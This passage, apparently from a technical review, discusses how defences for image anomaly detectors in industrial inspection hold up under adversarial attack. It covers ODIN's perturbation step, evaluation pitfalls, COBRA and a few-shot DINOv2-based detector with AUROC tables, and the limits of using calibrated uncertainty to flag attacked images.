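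This argument does not carry over directly to anomaly detection. Raising a classifier's confidence in its label leaves the label unchanged, but an anomaly detector uses the confidence as its score, so the same step can change which inputs it flags. The experiments measure classification accuracy rather than AUROC, and they apply to anomaly detectors only by analogy. They still show that a gradient step can seem protective when it has only made the attacker's gradients less useful.

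How robust a defence appears can depend on the attack used to test it. On photographs of house numbers, the defence by Hwang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 62.0% against images made to fool the undefended classifier, but 29.1% against an attack that took the defence into account. Testing software can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One standard package returns the original image when its attack fails to fool the undefended classifier, so a test that passes the package's output to the defended classifier may use mostly unaltered images.

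Croce and colleagues recommend comparing each defence with the same classifier without it, under several kinds of attack, including attacks that use no gradients, attacks transferred from the undefended classifier, and attacks designed for the complete defence. If the defence is random, the evaluation should average over its randomness or hold it fixed. An attack designed for the defence should do more damage than one that ignores it. If it does not, the test has probably failed to find a strong attack. They also recommend weighing any gain against the extra computation.

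The basic test of ODIN's perturbation step would compare the same detector at ε = 0 and at the chosen ε, with a separate attack designed for each.

### Newer defences for industrial inspection

COBRA, which Mirzaei and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, trains the detector to resist attacks. It uses normal images and generated anomalies, so it needs no photographs of real faults, and it trains on adversarially altered versions of both. It takes no gradient step at test time.

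Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, reran COBRA as a baseline. On MVTec-AD, its AUROC was 0.891 on unaltered images and 0.751 under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. PrincipaLS had reached only 0.243 on the same dataset with the same limit. The difference does not show how much generated anomalies help, because the two tests used different networks and attacks, and Lo and colleagues had shrunk the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

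Khan and Krawczyk's own detector needs photographs of only a few normal parts, for example four. It uses DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had trained without labels, to turn small patches of each photograph into features, which it stores. To score a new photograph, the detector measures how far each patch's features are from the most similar stored features, then averages the highest 1% of these distances.

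The defence has two parts. It scores eight copies of the photograph, seven of them shifted by random amounts of up to seven pixels, and takes the median score at each position. A small network also moves the features of each copy back towards those of unaltered normal images. With four stored photographs and pixel changes of up to 8/255, the AUROCs were:

| Data | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
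|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

VisA and MPDD also contain images of industrial products. The first attack on the defended detector resembles the attacks that the small network was trained to correct, which gives the defence an advantage. The adaptive attack accounts for the random shifts and the small network, and lowered AUROC by a further 0.091 on MVTec-AD. On VisA it was slightly weaker than the ordinary attack, so it did not find the most damaging alterations there. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the defence does not merely hide its gradients, but a stronger attack could still lower these figures.

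Changing the photograph contributed little to the ranking of whole images. Under the ordinary attack on MVTec-AD, the shifts alone gave an AUROC of 0.537, while correcting the features alone gave 0.784. Combining them gave 0.762 but located the faults much better. Because the shifts are random and do not follow a gradient, these results don't show how an ODIN-style step would perform.

### Flagging an attack and restoring the ranking

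A system could also try to detect attacked images and send them to a person for review. The original 2025 version of Khan and Krawczyk's study reported that Platt-scaled anomaly scores were more uncertain on attacked images than on unaltered ones. This could help to flag attacks, but Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot correct a ranking that an attack has changed.

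With the same Platt scaling as before (α = 2 and β = −4), a faulty part with a score of 2.9 has a calibrated probability of 0.86 of being anomalous. If an evader lowers the score to 2.0, the probability becomes 0.50, the most uncertain value, and an inspector might look at the part. But the part still ranks no higher than a sound part with a score of 2.0. If the evader lowers the score to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.05, so the detector wrongly classes the part as sound, with more confidence (0.95) than it had in the correct answer before the attack (0.86).

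When each image has only one score, flagging high uncertainty means flagging every score within a band around the point where the probability is 0.5. The scores of sound parts can also fall within this band, and a strong enough attack can push a faulty part's score all the way across it.

ODIN does not reliably detect attacks on the classifier either. Chen, Li and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to make the classifier mislabel them, without trying to fool the detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered images, ODIN flagged 4.0% of the altered ones, and plain softmax flagged 10.8%. They consider a low rate correct, because an altered picture of a dog still shows one of the normal classes, but anyone who wanted to detect tampering would need a different detector.

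Attacks do not always raise uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often made it more confident as well as less accurate. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) analyses attacks that target uncertainty directly, making a classifier either overconfident or underconfident, and argues that adversarial training narrows the range between the two. An attacker could use the first kind to avoid being flagged, or the second to have more sound parts flagged than inspectors can check.
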